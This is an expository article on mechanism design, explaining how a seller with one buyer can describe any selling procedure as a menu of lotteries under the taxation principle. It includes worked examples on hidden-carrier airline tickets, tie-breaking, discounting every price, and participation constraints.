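# Menus of lotteries and the taxation principle: describing every mechanism a seller can use with one buyer

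## A seller, one buyer and a menu of lotteries

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that studies how to write the rules of a transaction when the people in it hold private information. A menu of lotteries is one such set of rules: a list of offers from which a buyer picks one, each with a price and a probability of receiving each good. An ordinary price list is the simplest case, with every probability equal to zero or one. By the taxation principle, for any procedure a seller might use with a single buyer, however many questions, counter-offers or coin tosses it involves, there is a fixed menu that gives each kind of buyer the same chances at the same price. A seller looking for the most profitable procedure can therefore consider only menus.

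Travel companies sell something close to a lottery. The booking site Priceline offers "Express Deals" on flights, which Bennett (2026) describes on the company's behalf in *How to save big on your next trip with Priceline*. The traveller sees the dates, fare type and main conditions before paying, and learns the airline, flight times and routing afterwards. Hertz rents cars in the same way. *Price and Assortment Optimization under the Multinomial Logit Model with Opaque Products* (El Housni, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a search for cars at New York's JFK airport in which Hertz asked $74 for an economy car, $127 for a large sedan and $71 for a car of Hertz's choosing.

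### The model

One seller has k goods to offer to one buyer. The buyer's value for each good is the most the buyer would pay for it, and the list of these values, v = (v₁, …, v_k), is the buyer's type. Only the buyer knows v. The seller knows the probability distribution of v, which may be only the seller's belief, and the values of different goods may be correlated. The goods cost the seller nothing. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (Hart and Nisan, 2018) sets out this standard form of the model. The one buyer can also represent a whole market, since a monopolist who offers every customer the same terms and never runs out of stock faces the same problem with each customer.

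The seller moves first and commits, which means announcing the rules before the buyer acts and keeping to them even when breaking them would bring in more money.

A lottery is a pair (q, p), where q = (q₁, …, q_k) lists the probabilities of receiving each good and p is the price. Both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about averages. A buyer of type v who takes the lottery (q, p) expects a utility of

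q·v − p = q₁v₁ + … + q_k v_k − p.

The buyer and seller care only about the average payment, so p may be an expected payment. A menu is the set of lotteries the seller offers. The buyer is free to walk away, so every menu below includes the null lottery (0, 0), in which the buyer receives nothing and pays nothing.

Suppose airlines A and B fly the same route. A site sells a ticket on either airline for $200. It also sells a $170 ticket on one of the two, chosen by a fair coin flip after the buyer pays. Written as lotteries, the offers are ((1, 0), 200), ((0, 1), 200) and ((½, ½), 170). Three possible travellers would get the following utilities from these offers, in dollars.

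| Type (value of A, value of B) | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Hidden carrier | Null lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (230, 150) | 30 | −50 | 20 | 0 | A |
| (215, 165) | 15 | −35 | 20 | 0 | Hidden carrier |
| (150, 140) | −50 | −60 | −25 | 0 | Nothing |

The first traveller cares a good deal about the carrier and pays for certainty. The second cares less and takes the discount.

Real hidden-carrier sales fit this arithmetic only roughly, because the model assumes that the probabilities are public and that the buyer believes them. Priceline tells travellers the possible airlines and the number of stops, but not the probabilities. Chawla, Malec and Sivan (2010) acknowledged in *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* that Priceline's customers do not know the distribution, but considered the trade-off between uncertainty and price to be similar. El Housni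 and colleagues replace the expected value with other rules, such as valuing a hidden product at the customer's lowest or middle value among the products that might turn up. This can change a choice. If the second traveller assumes the worst, the hidden ticket gives a net value of 165 − 170 = −5, and the traveller buys A instead.

### Which probabilities the seller may offer

The set of allowed q depends on how the buyer values several goods together. An additive buyer values a set of goods at the sum of their values. A unit-demand buyer wants at most one good, as the traveller wants one seat. Hart and Nisan (2026) use the same utility formula for both cases in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* and vary only the set of allowed q.

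| Buyer | Without randomness | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| One good | q is 0 or 1 | q is any number from 0 to 1 |
| Additive, k goods | each qᵢ is 0 or 1 | any vector in [0,1]^k |
| Unit-demand, k goods | at most one qᵢ is 1, the rest are 0 | each qᵢ is at least 0, and they sum to at most 1 |

An additive buyer's expected value from a random draw depends only on the list of probabilities q. Take q = (½, ½). The seller could toss one coin and give both goods on heads and neither on tails, toss a separate coin for each good, or give the first good on heads and the second on tails. An additive buyer's expected value is ½v₁ + ½v₂ in each case. A unit-demand buyer has no use for a second good, so the draw must give at most one. The probabilities therefore sum to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability of getting nothing.

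Hart and Nisan point out in their 2018 paper that qᵢ can be the quantity of good i instead of a probability, if the good is infinitely divisible and its value is proportional to the amount. Half a kilo of coffee for certain is then worth the same to the buyer as an even chance of a whole kilo. Similarly, qᵢ can be the quality of good i if a version of quality ½ is worth half as much as the full version to every type. So results about lotteries also apply to how a firm should price small and large packs, or basic and premium versions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), its background paper for that year's economics prize, lists this pricing question among those the field has solved.

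A menu without randomness that sets one price for each good is an item pricing. Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2018), who study the unit-demand buyer in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, call a menu a lottery pricing if at least one entry allocates the good randomly.

### Direct mechanisms and their two constraints

A direct mechanism asks the buyer for a type and assigns a lottery to each possible report. It consists of two functions: q(v) gives the probabilities after the report v, and p(v) gives the price. The buyer may lie. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if lying never pays, that is, if for every true type v and every other type w

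q(v)·v − p(v) ≥ q(w)·v − p(w).

This means that, after paying, the buyer does at least as well with the lottery assigned to their true values as with the lottery assigned to any other values. The true type v multiplies the probabilities on both sides because a false report changes what the buyer gets but not the buyer's tastes. In the airline example, if the traveller with values (230, 150) claimed to have values (215, 165), they would get the hidden-carrier ticket, worth 20 to them after paying, instead of the ticket on A, worth 30.

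The mechanism is individually rational if, for every type v,

q(v)·v − p(v) ≥ 0.

In words, every type expects at least as much from taking part as from staying out, which is worth zero. The condition concerns expectations before the draw, so a buyer can still lose after it. The second traveller expects to gain $20 from the hidden-carrier ticket, but if the coin picks B, that traveller has paid $170 for a flight worth $165.

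The revenue of a mechanism is the expected payment, E[p(v)], over the distribution of types. If the three travellers are equally likely, the site earns (200 + 170 + 0)/3, or about $123 per visitor. The optimal revenue is the highest figure that incentive compatible and individually rational mechanisms can reach or approach. Hart and Nisan show in the 2026 paper that sometimes no mechanism reaches it. Suppose a single good is worth at least t to the buyer with probability 1/(t + 1), for every t ≥ 0. A posted price of p then earns p/(p + 1), which approaches 1 as p grows but never reaches it, and no other mechanism reaches 1 either. They also prove that an optimal mechanism exists whenever the values have a finite expectation, with any number of goods and for both additive and unit-demand buyers.

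The same paper shows that paying the buyer never raises revenue. If the lowest payment in a mechanism is negative, the seller can increase all payments by the same amount until the lowest is zero. The buyer still ranks the reports in the same order, every type is still willing to take part, and the seller earns more. The paper also shows that, among all mechanisms that leave each type equally well off, revenue is highest under seller-favourable tie-breaking, where an indifferent buyer takes the favourite entry with the highest price. A search for the highest revenue can therefore ignore the other mechanisms.

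Menu size is the number of entries that some type chooses, not counting the null lottery. The airline menu has size two if the three travellers are the only types, since none of them buys the ticket on B. Hart and Nisan introduced the count in this form; some papers also count the null lottery, which adds one. A menu without randomness has at most 2^k − 1 entries, one for each nonempty set of goods, while a menu of lotteries can have infinitely many.

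### The revelation principle

The revelation principle is the result that, for any procedure in which each type of buyer acts in its own best interest, some incentive compatible direct mechanism gives each type the same lottery as the original procedure. Few sellers ask customers to list their valuations, but the principle also covers haggling, sales and offers that expire.

To prove this, take any procedure and let m(v) be the course of action that a buyer of type v takes in it. Suppose the seller instead asks the buyer to report a type and, after the report w, carries out m(w) on the buyer's behalf. A buyer of type v who reports w then gets the same outcome as from following m(w) in the original procedure. Since m(v) was the best course for that buyer in the original procedure, it is best to report v truthfully in the new one.

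Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) explain that participants need not lie because "the mechanism lies for them."

A seller with one good might haggle by first asking for $10. If the buyer refuses, the seller tosses a coin, offers the good for $6 on heads, and ends the conversation on tails. A buyer with value v gets v − 10 by accepting at once. Refusing is worth ½(v − 6) to anyone who would pay $6. Accepting is at least as good when v − 10 ≥ ½(v − 6), which means v ≥ 14. The direct mechanism therefore assigns the lottery (1, 10) to reports of 14 or more, (½, 3) to reports from 6 up to 14, and (0, 0) to anything lower. The 3 is an expected payment, $6 with probability one half. This calculation assumes the seller can commit to ending the conversation on tails. The buyer may well still pay $6 at that point, so the seller would like to reopen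 the conversation, and the calculation no longer holds if the buyer expects that.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, several researchers extended it independently in the following years, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form, which also covers procedures with many stages and participants who take hidden actions. The Academy notes that a procedure with several participants can have more than one equilibrium, and the principle does not determine which one they will play. With a single buyer, the only ambiguity is what the buyer does when indifferent, and the tie-breaking rule specifies this.

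The principle still leaves the seller with a very large search. A direct mechanism can be any function on the set of types, and incentive compatibility compares every type with every other. With two goods whose values are whole dollars from 1 to 100, there are 10,000 types. The mechanism specifies two probabilities and a price for each, and these 30,000 numbers have to satisfy almost 100 million incentive constraints. With continuous values, both counts are infinite. Economists have exact solutions only for particular families of distributions. Chen (2026), in *Optimally Selling Heterogeneous Objects by Quantity*, adds to these solutions and reviews why the general problem remains hard. The best mechanism may have to randomise, it may need infinitely many menu entries, and its revenue need not rise when the buyer's values shift upward.

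The taxation principle replaces the arbitrary function with a list that a seller can write down. To use it, the seller has to turn a procedure into a menu and a menu back into a direct mechanism, and make sure that every type is willing to take part. The buyer's utility function lets the seller check a proposed mechanism without comparing all pairs of types. With a single good, the best mechanism is one posted price. With several goods, the seller has to compute the best menu from a list of types or from samples, and find out when lotteries earn more than plain prices and how long the best menu gets. The seller then has to shorten the menu at a known loss of revenue and compare the result with item prices or one price for the whole bundle. Finally, the seller has to check that the buyer and the setting meet the assumptions behind these steps, which the traveller who did not know the odds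 failed to meet.

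## Turning a mechanism into a menu and a menu into a mechanism

A direct mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when it gives every type a favourite entry from one fixed menu M. This is the taxation principle, in the form in which Dughmi and colleagues use it. In symbols, the lottery (q(v), p(v)) that type v receives belongs to M, and

q(v)·v − p(v) ≥ q·v − p for every entry (q, p) in M.

### The proof in both directions

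Suppose first that a direct mechanism is incentive compatible, and let M be the set of lotteries it assigns to the possible reports. A buyer of type v can obtain any lottery in M by reporting a type that receives it. Incentive compatibility means that the buyer does at least as well by reporting v as by reporting any other type, so the lottery assigned to v is a favourite of the buyer's in M.

Conversely, suppose that a mechanism gives every type a favourite entry from a fixed menu M. Every report gets the buyer some entry of M, and the truthful report gets a favourite, so the buyer never gains by lying.

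The second half of the proof needs a menu that stays the same whatever the buyer reports, as Cai and Huang (2012) note for the one-buyer case in *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions*. Suppose a hotel asks guests whether they are travelling on business, then quotes $200 to those who answer yes and $120 to everyone else. Business travellers can answer no, so every guest faces the same menu of two prices and nobody picks the higher one.

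The same reasoning applies to any two entries with the same probabilities. If M contains (q, p) and (q, p′) with p′ greater than p, every type gets p′ − p more utility from the first entry than from the second, so no type chooses the second. The price therefore depends only on the probabilities the buyer gets, not on the buyer's type. For the same reason, Hart and Nisan can measure the size of a menu by counting the different lists of probabilities in it.

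A seller can also derive a menu from a procedure without first writing down the direct mechanism. In the earlier haggling example, the buyer can accept the first price, hold out for the lower one or refuse both. These three plans lead to the lotteries (1, 10), (½, 3) and (0, 0), which make up the menu. The same method works for longer procedures, because every complete plan for responding to the seller leads to some probability of getting each good and some average payment. Unlike a menu built from a direct mechanism, a menu built from plans may include entries that no type chooses.

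### A menu for three types

In a small example from *Maximal revenue with multiple goods* (Hart and Reny, 2015), a seller has two goods and one additive buyer, who is equally likely to be type A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) or C = (3, 3). The mechanism gives A good 1 with probability ½ at a price of 0.5, gives B good 2 at a price of 2, and gives C both goods at a price of 5. The 0.5 may be an expected payment, such as 1 charged only if the buyer gets the good.

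Collecting the three lotteries and adding the null lottery gives the menu

{ ((0, 0), 0), ((½, 0), 0.5), ((0, 1), 2), ((1, 1), 5) }.

Each type's utility from each entry is as follows.

| Type | Nothing, for 0 | Half a chance of good 1, for 0.5 | Good 2, for 2 | Both goods, for 5 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | Half a chance of good 1 |
| B = (0, 2) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −3 | Good 2 |
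| C = (3, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both goods |

In each row, the type receives an entry with the highest utility, so the mechanism is incentive compatible. It earns (0.5 + 2 + 5)/3 = 2.5 on average, which Hart and Reny prove is the most any mechanism can earn from these types. Every type is indifferent between its own entry and at least one other. Ties like these are common in the most profitable menus, because the seller raises prices until any further increase would make some type switch.

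Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, use "taxation principle" for the narrower statement that the price depends only on what the buyer gets. That condition alone does not make a mechanism incentive compatible. Suppose the seller swaps the lotteries of A and C, so that A pays 5 for both goods and C pays 0.5 for a 50% chance of getting good 1. Each lottery still has a single price, but A now has a utility of 1 − 5 = −4 and would rather claim to be C, for a utility of 0. Ron and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that each buyer must get a bundle that maximises value minus price.

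A menu also determines the outcome for types the seller never considered. A buyer with values (4, 1) gets 1.5 from a 50% chance of good 1, −1 from good 2 and 0 from both goods, so she takes the 50% chance of good 1. Hart and Reny prove that an incentive compatible mechanism for any limited set of types extends to all types, and that the extension needs no new entries except limits of entries already on the menu.

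Different menus can produce the same mechanism, because the seller can always add entries that are too expensive to attract anyone. Suppose the seller adds good 1 on its own, with certainty, at a price p, and wants to leave what A, B and C get unchanged. C would gain 3 − p from the new entry, compared with 1 from the current choice, so p must be at least 2. Neither A nor B wants good 1 at that price. If p is exactly 2, C is indifferent and still gets the bundle, because ties are broken in the seller's favour.

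The lowest harmless price is higher if other types are possible. A buyer who values good 1 at 10 and good 2 at nothing would buy the bundle at 5 to get good 1, and would switch to good 1 alone at any price below 5. Hart and Reny define the lowest harmless price of every lottery by applying this test to all types with nonnegative values. The lowest harmless price of good 1 in this example is 5, the same as for the bundle.

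### Menus without a best entry

A seller who starts with a list of lotteries has to make sure that every type has a best entry in it. Suppose there is one good, and the menu contains every lottery (q, q/2) with q less than 1, where q is the probability of getting the good and q/2 is the price. A buyer of value 1 gets utility q − q/2 = q/2 from such an entry. This utility rises towards ½ as q increases but never reaches it, so no entry is best for this buyer and the menu does not define a mechanism. Adding the entry (1, ½) solves the problem.

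The general remedy is to use a closed menu, one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its entries. Every finite menu is closed. If a closed menu includes the null lottery and has no negative prices, every type has a favourite entry. A buyer of type v prefers the null lottery to any entry that costs more than v₁ + … + v_k. The remaining entries have probabilities between 0 and 1 and prices between 0 and v₁ + … + v_k, so they form a closed and bounded set. Utility is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on this set.

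If a type had a favourite entry before the missing limits were added to the menu, that entry remains a favourite, although a new entry may tie with it. This is because a type's utility from a limit entry is the limit of its utilities from the entries in the sequence, so it cannot exceed a level that the type could already get arbitrarily close to.

The limits can be missing even when the menu comes from an incentive compatible mechanism. Suppose a buyer's value for a single good can be any number v with 0 ≤ v < 1, and the mechanism gives type v the lottery (v, v²/2). The menu is then the set of all (q, q²/2) with 0 ≤ q < 1. Type v gets qv − q²/2 from the entry (q, q²/2), which is highest at q = v, so every type gets its favourite entry. But a new buyer with value exactly 1 has no favourite until the seller adds (1, ½). This is why Hart and Reny allow for limits when they extend a mechanism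 to new types.

### Ties

Even when every type has a favourite option, ties may leave a menu's revenue undetermined. Suppose the buyer is certain to value a single good at 1 and the price is 1. Buying and not buying then both give a utility of 0. The revenue is 1 if the buyer buys and 0 otherwise, and both responses are consistent with the menu and incentive compatible.

The ties in the three-type example have a similar effect. If each tie goes against the seller, A and B take nothing and C takes a 50% chance of getting good 1. The average revenue is then 0.5/3, or about 0.17, instead of 2.5. Each type of buyer gets the same utility in both cases.

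Seller-favourable tie-breaking selects the 2.5, because each indifferent type takes the favourite with the highest price. This rule also needs a closed menu. If the menu consists of the lotteries (q, q/2) with q less than 1, a buyer of value ½ gets utility 0 from every entry. Their prices approach ½, but there is no highest price until the seller adds (1, ½).

Hart and Reny prove that every incentive compatible mechanism has a seller-favourable version, which gives each type the same utility and collects at least as much from each type. Its menu contains only entries of the original menu and their limits. They find the entry for type v by taking a limit of the entries that the slightly larger types (1 + 1/n)v choose as n grows.

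The percentage increase breaks ties in the seller's favour. If a buyer with values v is indifferent between two entries, the more expensive one has the higher value q·v, because value minus price is the same for both. Raising all values by 1% therefore adds more to the value of the expensive entry. For example, a buyer with values (3.03, 3.03) gets 1.015 net of price from half a chance of good 1, 1.03 from good 2 and 1.06 from both goods, and so strictly prefers to pay 5 for both.

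### Discounting every price

A seller cannot dictate which entry an indifferent buyer chooses, but a small percentage discount on the whole menu makes the buyer prefer the more expensive entry and costs the seller almost nothing.

Multiply every price by 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Let (q, p) be the entry that type v takes on the original menu, with any tie-breaking rule, including the seller-favourable one. Let q′ be the probabilities that v chooses on the discounted menu, let p′ be the original price of that entry, and suppose nothing about how v breaks ties there. On the original menu v did at least as well with (q, p) as with (q′, p′):

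q·v − p ≥ q′·v − p′.

On the discounted menu v does at least as well with the new choice as with the old one:

q′·v − (1 − ε)p′ ≥ q·v − (1 − ε)p.

When we add the two inequalities, q·v and q′·v appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves

−p − (1 − ε)p′ ≥ −p′ − (1 − ε)p,

which simplifies to εp′ ≥ εp, and so to p′ ≥ p. The entry that v now chooses had an original price at least as high as that of the entry v used to take. The buyer therefore pays (1 − ε)p′, which is at least (1 − ε)p. Since this is true of every type, it is also true on average, and the seller keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the original revenue however the buyer breaks ties.

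With a 1% discount, the prices in the three-type example become 0.495, 1.98 and 4.95. A now gains 0.005 from half a chance of good 1 and B gains 0.02 from good 2, so both strictly prefer buying to staying out. C gains 1.005 from the half chance, 1.02 from good 2 and 1.05 from the bundle. No ties remain, and the revenue is 2.475.

The discount has to be a percentage. If the seller instead takes one cent off each price, C gets 1.01 from each of the three paid entries and is still indifferent among them. A percentage discount is largest on the most expensive entry, so a buyer who was indifferent now chooses that entry, as the seller wants. It is also equivalent to the percentage increase in values that Hart and Reny use to break ties. A buyer whose prices are multiplied by 1 − ε ranks the entries as a buyer with values v/(1 − ε) does at the original prices.

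Discounting also helps a seller whose estimate of the buyer's values is slightly wrong. Hart and Nisan (2025) begin *The Root of Revenue Continuity* with a good priced at $1. A buyer who values it at $1.01 pays $1, but a buyer who values it at $0.99 pays nothing. If the seller knows only that the value is within two cents of $1.01, a price of $0.98 always sells the good and earns at most two cents less than the $1 price would.

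The two inequalities give a general version of this protection. Suppose the seller designed the menu for type v, but the buyer's true type is w. The first inequality still uses v and the second now uses w, so the values no longer cancel. Adding the inequalities gives

(q − q′)·(v − w) ≥ ε(p − p′).

Each coordinate of q − q′ lies between −1 and 1, so the left side is at most the sum of the errors |vᵢ − wᵢ| over all the goods. If d is an upper bound on this sum for every type, then p′ ≥ p − d/ε, and the buyer pays at least (1 − ε)(p − d/ε). The discounted menu therefore earns at least (1 − ε)(R − d/ε), where R is the revenue the seller expected.

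The discount must therefore be small, but large compared with the error. Suppose each type's values in the three-type example may be off by 0.01 in total, and the discount is only 0.1%. If A's true value for good 1 is 0.99, B's true value for good 2 is 1.99, and C's true values are (3, 2.99), then A and B buy nothing, C takes a 50% chance of good 1, and revenue is back to about 0.17.

Hart and Nisan show that the bound is highest when ε = √(d/R), if d < R. In this example, that is a discount of about 6.3%, which guarantees revenue of about 2.19. The bound is loose here, since a discount of just over 1% keeps all three types on their intended entries and earns about 2.47.

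Hart and Nisan attribute the idea of adjusting all the prices together to Nisan, as did a 2008 paper by Balcan, Blum, Hartline and Mansour. *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019) also credits Nisan and calls such arguments "nudge-and-round". Most of them cut the prices and then round the menu entries. Hart and Nisan's version changes only the prices, not the probabilities.

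### The principle in taxation, economics and computer science

The taxation principle gets its name from public finance. A government can observe how much people earn, but not how easily they could earn more. It could ask people about their abilities and assign each person an income and a tax bill, or it could publish a tax schedule and let everyone decide how much to earn. The schedule is a menu, with incomes in place of lotteries and taxes in place of prices. Two people with the same income pay the same tax, even if one had to work much harder to earn that income.

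Dierker and Haller (1990), in *Tax systems and direct mechanisms in large finite economies*, credit Peter Hammond (1979) and Roger Guesnerie (1981) with showing that tax systems and anonymous direct mechanisms are equivalent in economies with a continuum of people. A mechanism is anonymous if the outcome depends on what a person reports and not on the person's name. Dierker and Haller found counterparts of this result for large finite economies. In a continuum, each person is negligible, so nobody can change the tax schedule by reporting something different. A single buyer facing a fixed menu can't change it either, even without a large population.

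The equivalence can fail when the designer restricts one side without restricting the other to match, as Spiritus, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal taxation with multiple incomes and types*. They compare two ways of finding the best tax: choosing the schedule directly, and choosing each type's income and tax. The principle suggests that the two must agree, but in practice researchers assume a smooth schedule in the first approach and a smooth allocation in the second. These assumptions exclude cases in which different types choose the same income, or in which a small change in type makes income jump. They show that the two approaches give equivalent formulas under suitable assumptions when there are as many kinds of income as hidden characteristics.

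A seller who uses calculus to design a menu should be careful for the same reason. When types vary continuously and the menu is short, whole regions of types choose the same entry, and the choice jumps at the border between two regions. Smoothness excludes both features, so a method that assumes it would never find such a menu, even if it were the best one.

Jean-Charles Rochet's *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985) connected the principle with partial differential equations. The principle predates the paper, which cites Hammond's 1979 article. According to Hart and Reny, the description of all incentive compatible mechanisms for a buyer with utility q·v − p dates to Rochet's paper. A mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when the buyer's utility is a convex function of the type and the probabilities q(v) are slopes of that function at v.

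Hamilton–Jacobi equations come from mechanics and optimal control. They relate the rate at which a quantity changes over time to its slope in space. A menu can produce one as follows. Suppose a seller offers a good in different qualities y at prices P(y), and a buyer gets xy − ty²/2 − P(y) from quality y. The number x measures how much the buyer likes quality, and t measures how quickly extra quality loses its appeal. Let u(x, t) be the most that the buyer can get. If x rises slightly, u rises at the rate y, where y is the quality the buyer chooses. If t rises slightly, u falls at the rate y²/2. Therefore

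∂u/∂t + ½(∂u/∂x)² = 0

wherever these derivatives exist. The prices do not appear in the equation, so every menu gives a solution to it. The menu determines the starting values u(x, 0), which are the highest values of xy − P(y), and t plays the part of time. A buyer with several characteristics like t leads to several equations of this kind, each with its own "time", which is the multi-time case in Rochet's title.

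Economists and computer scientists credit the taxation principle differently. The economists Spiritus and colleagues cite Hammond. Among computer scientists, Ron and colleagues trace the fact back to at least Hammond and the name to Guesnerie, while Dughmi and colleagues call the principle well known and cite nobody. Chawla and colleagues introduce the one-buyer problem by describing a randomised mechanism as a list of prices for lotteries, without naming a principle.

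The difference probably reflects what researchers in each field needed to prove. In public finance, economists used the equivalence to determine which outcomes a government could reach through taxes alone, and they had to prove it for a whole population at once. With one buyer, the result follows in a few lines from the definition of incentive compatibility, so an author can easily treat it as common knowledge.

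## Securing participation with the null lottery

The taxation principle describes how a buyer chooses among the entries of a menu, but not whether the buyer would rather stay out. Dughmi and colleagues therefore state it for menus with any prices, then add the null lottery (0, 0) to every menu so that no buyer expects to lose by taking part. This works because an incentive compatible mechanism is individually rational exactly when the seller can add (0, 0) to its menu without any type strictly preferring it to the entry it already chooses.

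The null lottery gives every type a utility of 0·v − 0 = 0, so type v strictly prefers it to the assigned lottery exactly when q(v)·v − p(v) < 0, that is, when individual rationality fails for v. If individual rationality holds for every type, each type's assigned lottery is still among its favourites after the null lottery is added to the menu, so each type can keep choosing it.

*Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) defines a menu as the set of assigned lotteries together with the null lottery, (0, 0). The two constraints then become the single requirement that each type receives a favourite lottery from this set.

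Suppose the seller in the earlier three-type example adds a compulsory fee of 1 to every purchase, so that A, B and C owe 1.5, 3 and 6. The fee does not change how anyone ranks the three purchases, so nobody gains by lying. A and B now each get a payoff of −1, and C gets 0. If nobody could leave, revenue would rise from 2.5 to 3.5, and the seller could increase it without limit by raising the fee. With the null lottery on the menu, A and B take it, only C pays, and the seller earns 6/3 = 2.

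An income tax is compulsory in this way because a resident who earns nothing still takes the tax schedule's entry for zero income. The tax there may be positive, as with a poll tax, or negative, as with a benefit, so the menu need not contain "earn nothing, pay nothing". A poll tax is limited by what people can pay and by the government's aims, but not by whether people agree to take part.

### Which type to check

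Individual rationality is one inequality for each type, but the seller can often check a single one. Suppose there is a lowest type v⁰, meaning that no other type values any good less than v⁰ does. Let (q⁰, p⁰) be the lottery that v⁰ takes. Any other type v could take it too, and would get

q⁰·v − p⁰ ≥ q⁰·v⁰ − p⁰,

because probabilities are never negative and v is at least as large as v⁰ in every coordinate. So if the lowest type is willing to take part, every type is.

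Participation is simplest to check when the lowest type values every good at zero. Its utility is minus the price it pays, so it takes part only if that price is zero or less. If the seller also never pays the buyer, the price must be zero. Hart and Nisan therefore treat the zero type as paying nothing and getting zero utility throughout.

When the lowest type ends up with a positive utility, the seller is charging too little. Suppose the travel site from the first section cuts its fares to $140 for a ticket on either named airline and $110 for the hidden carrier. The lowest of the three types is (150, 140), who now gains 145 − 110 = $35 from the hidden carrier. The other two gain at least as much, so nobody takes the null lottery. The site can add $35 to all three fares:

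| Type | Choice | Gain at the low fares | Gain after adding $35 | Payment after adding $35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (230, 150) | A | 90 | 55 | 175 |
| (215, 165) | Hidden carrier | 80 | 45 | 145 |
| (150, 140) | Hidden carrier | 35 | 0 | 145 |

All three travellers make the same choice as before, and average revenue rises by $35, from $120 to $155. The lowest type is now indifferent between buying and leaving, and buys because ties are broken in the seller's favour. *Bundling Complements* (Zhong, 2026) uses this argument to set the lowest type's utility to zero for a buyer who may value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. The argument requires only that a higher type values every bundle at least as much as a lower type does.

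The argument does not imply that the lowest type should buy something. Its utility is also zero if it takes the null lottery, and a seller may earn more by pricing it out.

A lowest type does not always exist. In the three-type example, A = (1, 0) values the second good less than B = (0, 2) does, but values the first good more, so the seller has to check both. C is above both, so the seller doesn't need to check it. In general, the seller checks every type that has no other type below it, and can raise prices by the smallest utility among those types.

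When buyers differ in which good they prefer, the type with the least to gain may lie in the middle. Suppose a unit-demand buyer has values (10, 2), (6, 6) or (2, 10), and each good costs 6. The three types gain 4, 0 and 4, so the middle type is indifferent between buying and taking the null lottery. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) studies buyers whose ideal products differ in this way, and notes that checking participation for a single extreme type does not guarantee it for every type.

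Similar reasoning shows why no type leaves when the seller removes negative prices, as in the first section. If the menu contains a $10 welcome bonus, with or without some chance of a good, every type gains at least $10. The seller can therefore add $10 to every price except that of the null lottery, and every type will still be willing to take part. Removing negative prices makes sense only when the aim is revenue. A government that pays benefits wants the recipients to be better off, so it would not take the money back.

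### Before the draw and after it

So far the buyer decides whether to take part before the seller draws the outcome, so the mechanism only has to leave the buyer no worse off on average. Economists call this interim individual rationality. A stricter condition, ex-post individual rationality, requires that the buyer pay no more than the value of what they receive, whatever the draw.

Suppose a seller offers the lottery "good 1 or good 2, each with probability ½, for a price of 4" to a buyer whose type is either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each type has an expected utility of 5 − 4 = 1, so both want to take part. If the buyer pays in advance, however, each type has a 50% chance of paying 4 for a good it values at 0.

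The seller might try to avoid this by charging x₁ on delivery of good 1 and x₂ on delivery of good 2. To keep the average charge at 4, x₁ + x₂ must equal 8. But type (10, 0) has no use for good 2, so x₂ cannot exceed 0, and x₁ cannot exceed 0 because type (0, 10) has no use for good 1. No pair of delivery prices meets all three conditions.

The way out is to let the delivery prices depend on the reported type. Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, charge a buyer who reported v and receives good j

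p·v_j / (q·v).

The charge for each good that arrives is its reported value times the fraction p/(q·v). If several goods arrive together, the buyer pays the sum of their charges. Interim individual rationality means that p is at most q·v, so the fraction is at most 1 and no charge exceeds the value of the good. Good j arrives with probability q_j, so the expected charge is the sum of q_j·p·v_j/(q·v) over all goods, which equals p. If q·v is zero, p must be zero and the seller charges nothing.

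For the lottery above, four types would face the following charges.

| Type | Expected value of the lottery | Charge for good 1 | Charge for good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| (9, 3) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A buyer who reports w receives the goods with probabilities q(w) and pays p(w) on average, whatever the buyer's true type. The expected gain or loss from lying is therefore the same as with payment in advance.

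This holds only if the buyer must accept and pay for whichever good the lottery delivers. Suppose type (10, 0) claims to be (0, 10). Good 1 is then free, and good 2 costs 8. If the buyer must pay for good 2, the lie yields 5 − 4 = 1, the same as the truth. If the buyer may return good 2 and pay nothing, the lie yields 5. So the rule protects an honest buyer from regret, but the seller cannot also let every buyer refuse the good after the draw.

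With a right of refusal, the seller could instead charge 8 for either good. Types (10, 0) and (0, 10) would each accept the good they like and refuse the other, so their expected utility would still be 1 and their average payment would still be 4. But type (5, 5) would refuse both goods and lose the utility of 1 that it got from the original lottery.

*How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025) proves that a seller never earns more by charging on delivery than by charging in advance, whether or not the buyer may refuse the item. Any menu with delivery prices can be replaced by one with only advance prices that gives the same utilities and revenue. For the menu that charges 8 on delivery with a right of refusal, the replacement offers two lotteries, a 1/2 chance of good 1 and a 1/2 chance of good 2, each at an advance price of 4.

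Daskalakis and Weinberg's rule requires a longer list of offers. The four types in the table all take the same lottery at the same expected price, but the seller has to write down four schedules of charges. Some types can share a schedule. Charges of 4 and 4 suit everyone who values both goods at 4 or more. But a type whose two values sum to exactly 8 needs charges equal to those values, since the charges also have to sum to 8. If such types form a continuum, a single lottery needs infinitely many schedules. Menu size doesn't reflect these extra schedules because it counts lists of probabilities.

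With one good, the difficulty disappears because the charge p·v/(q·v) equals p/q for every type. The haggling seller in the first section charged this way. The lottery (½, 3) meant paying $6 if the good arrived, and no buyer who valued the good at less than $6 took it.

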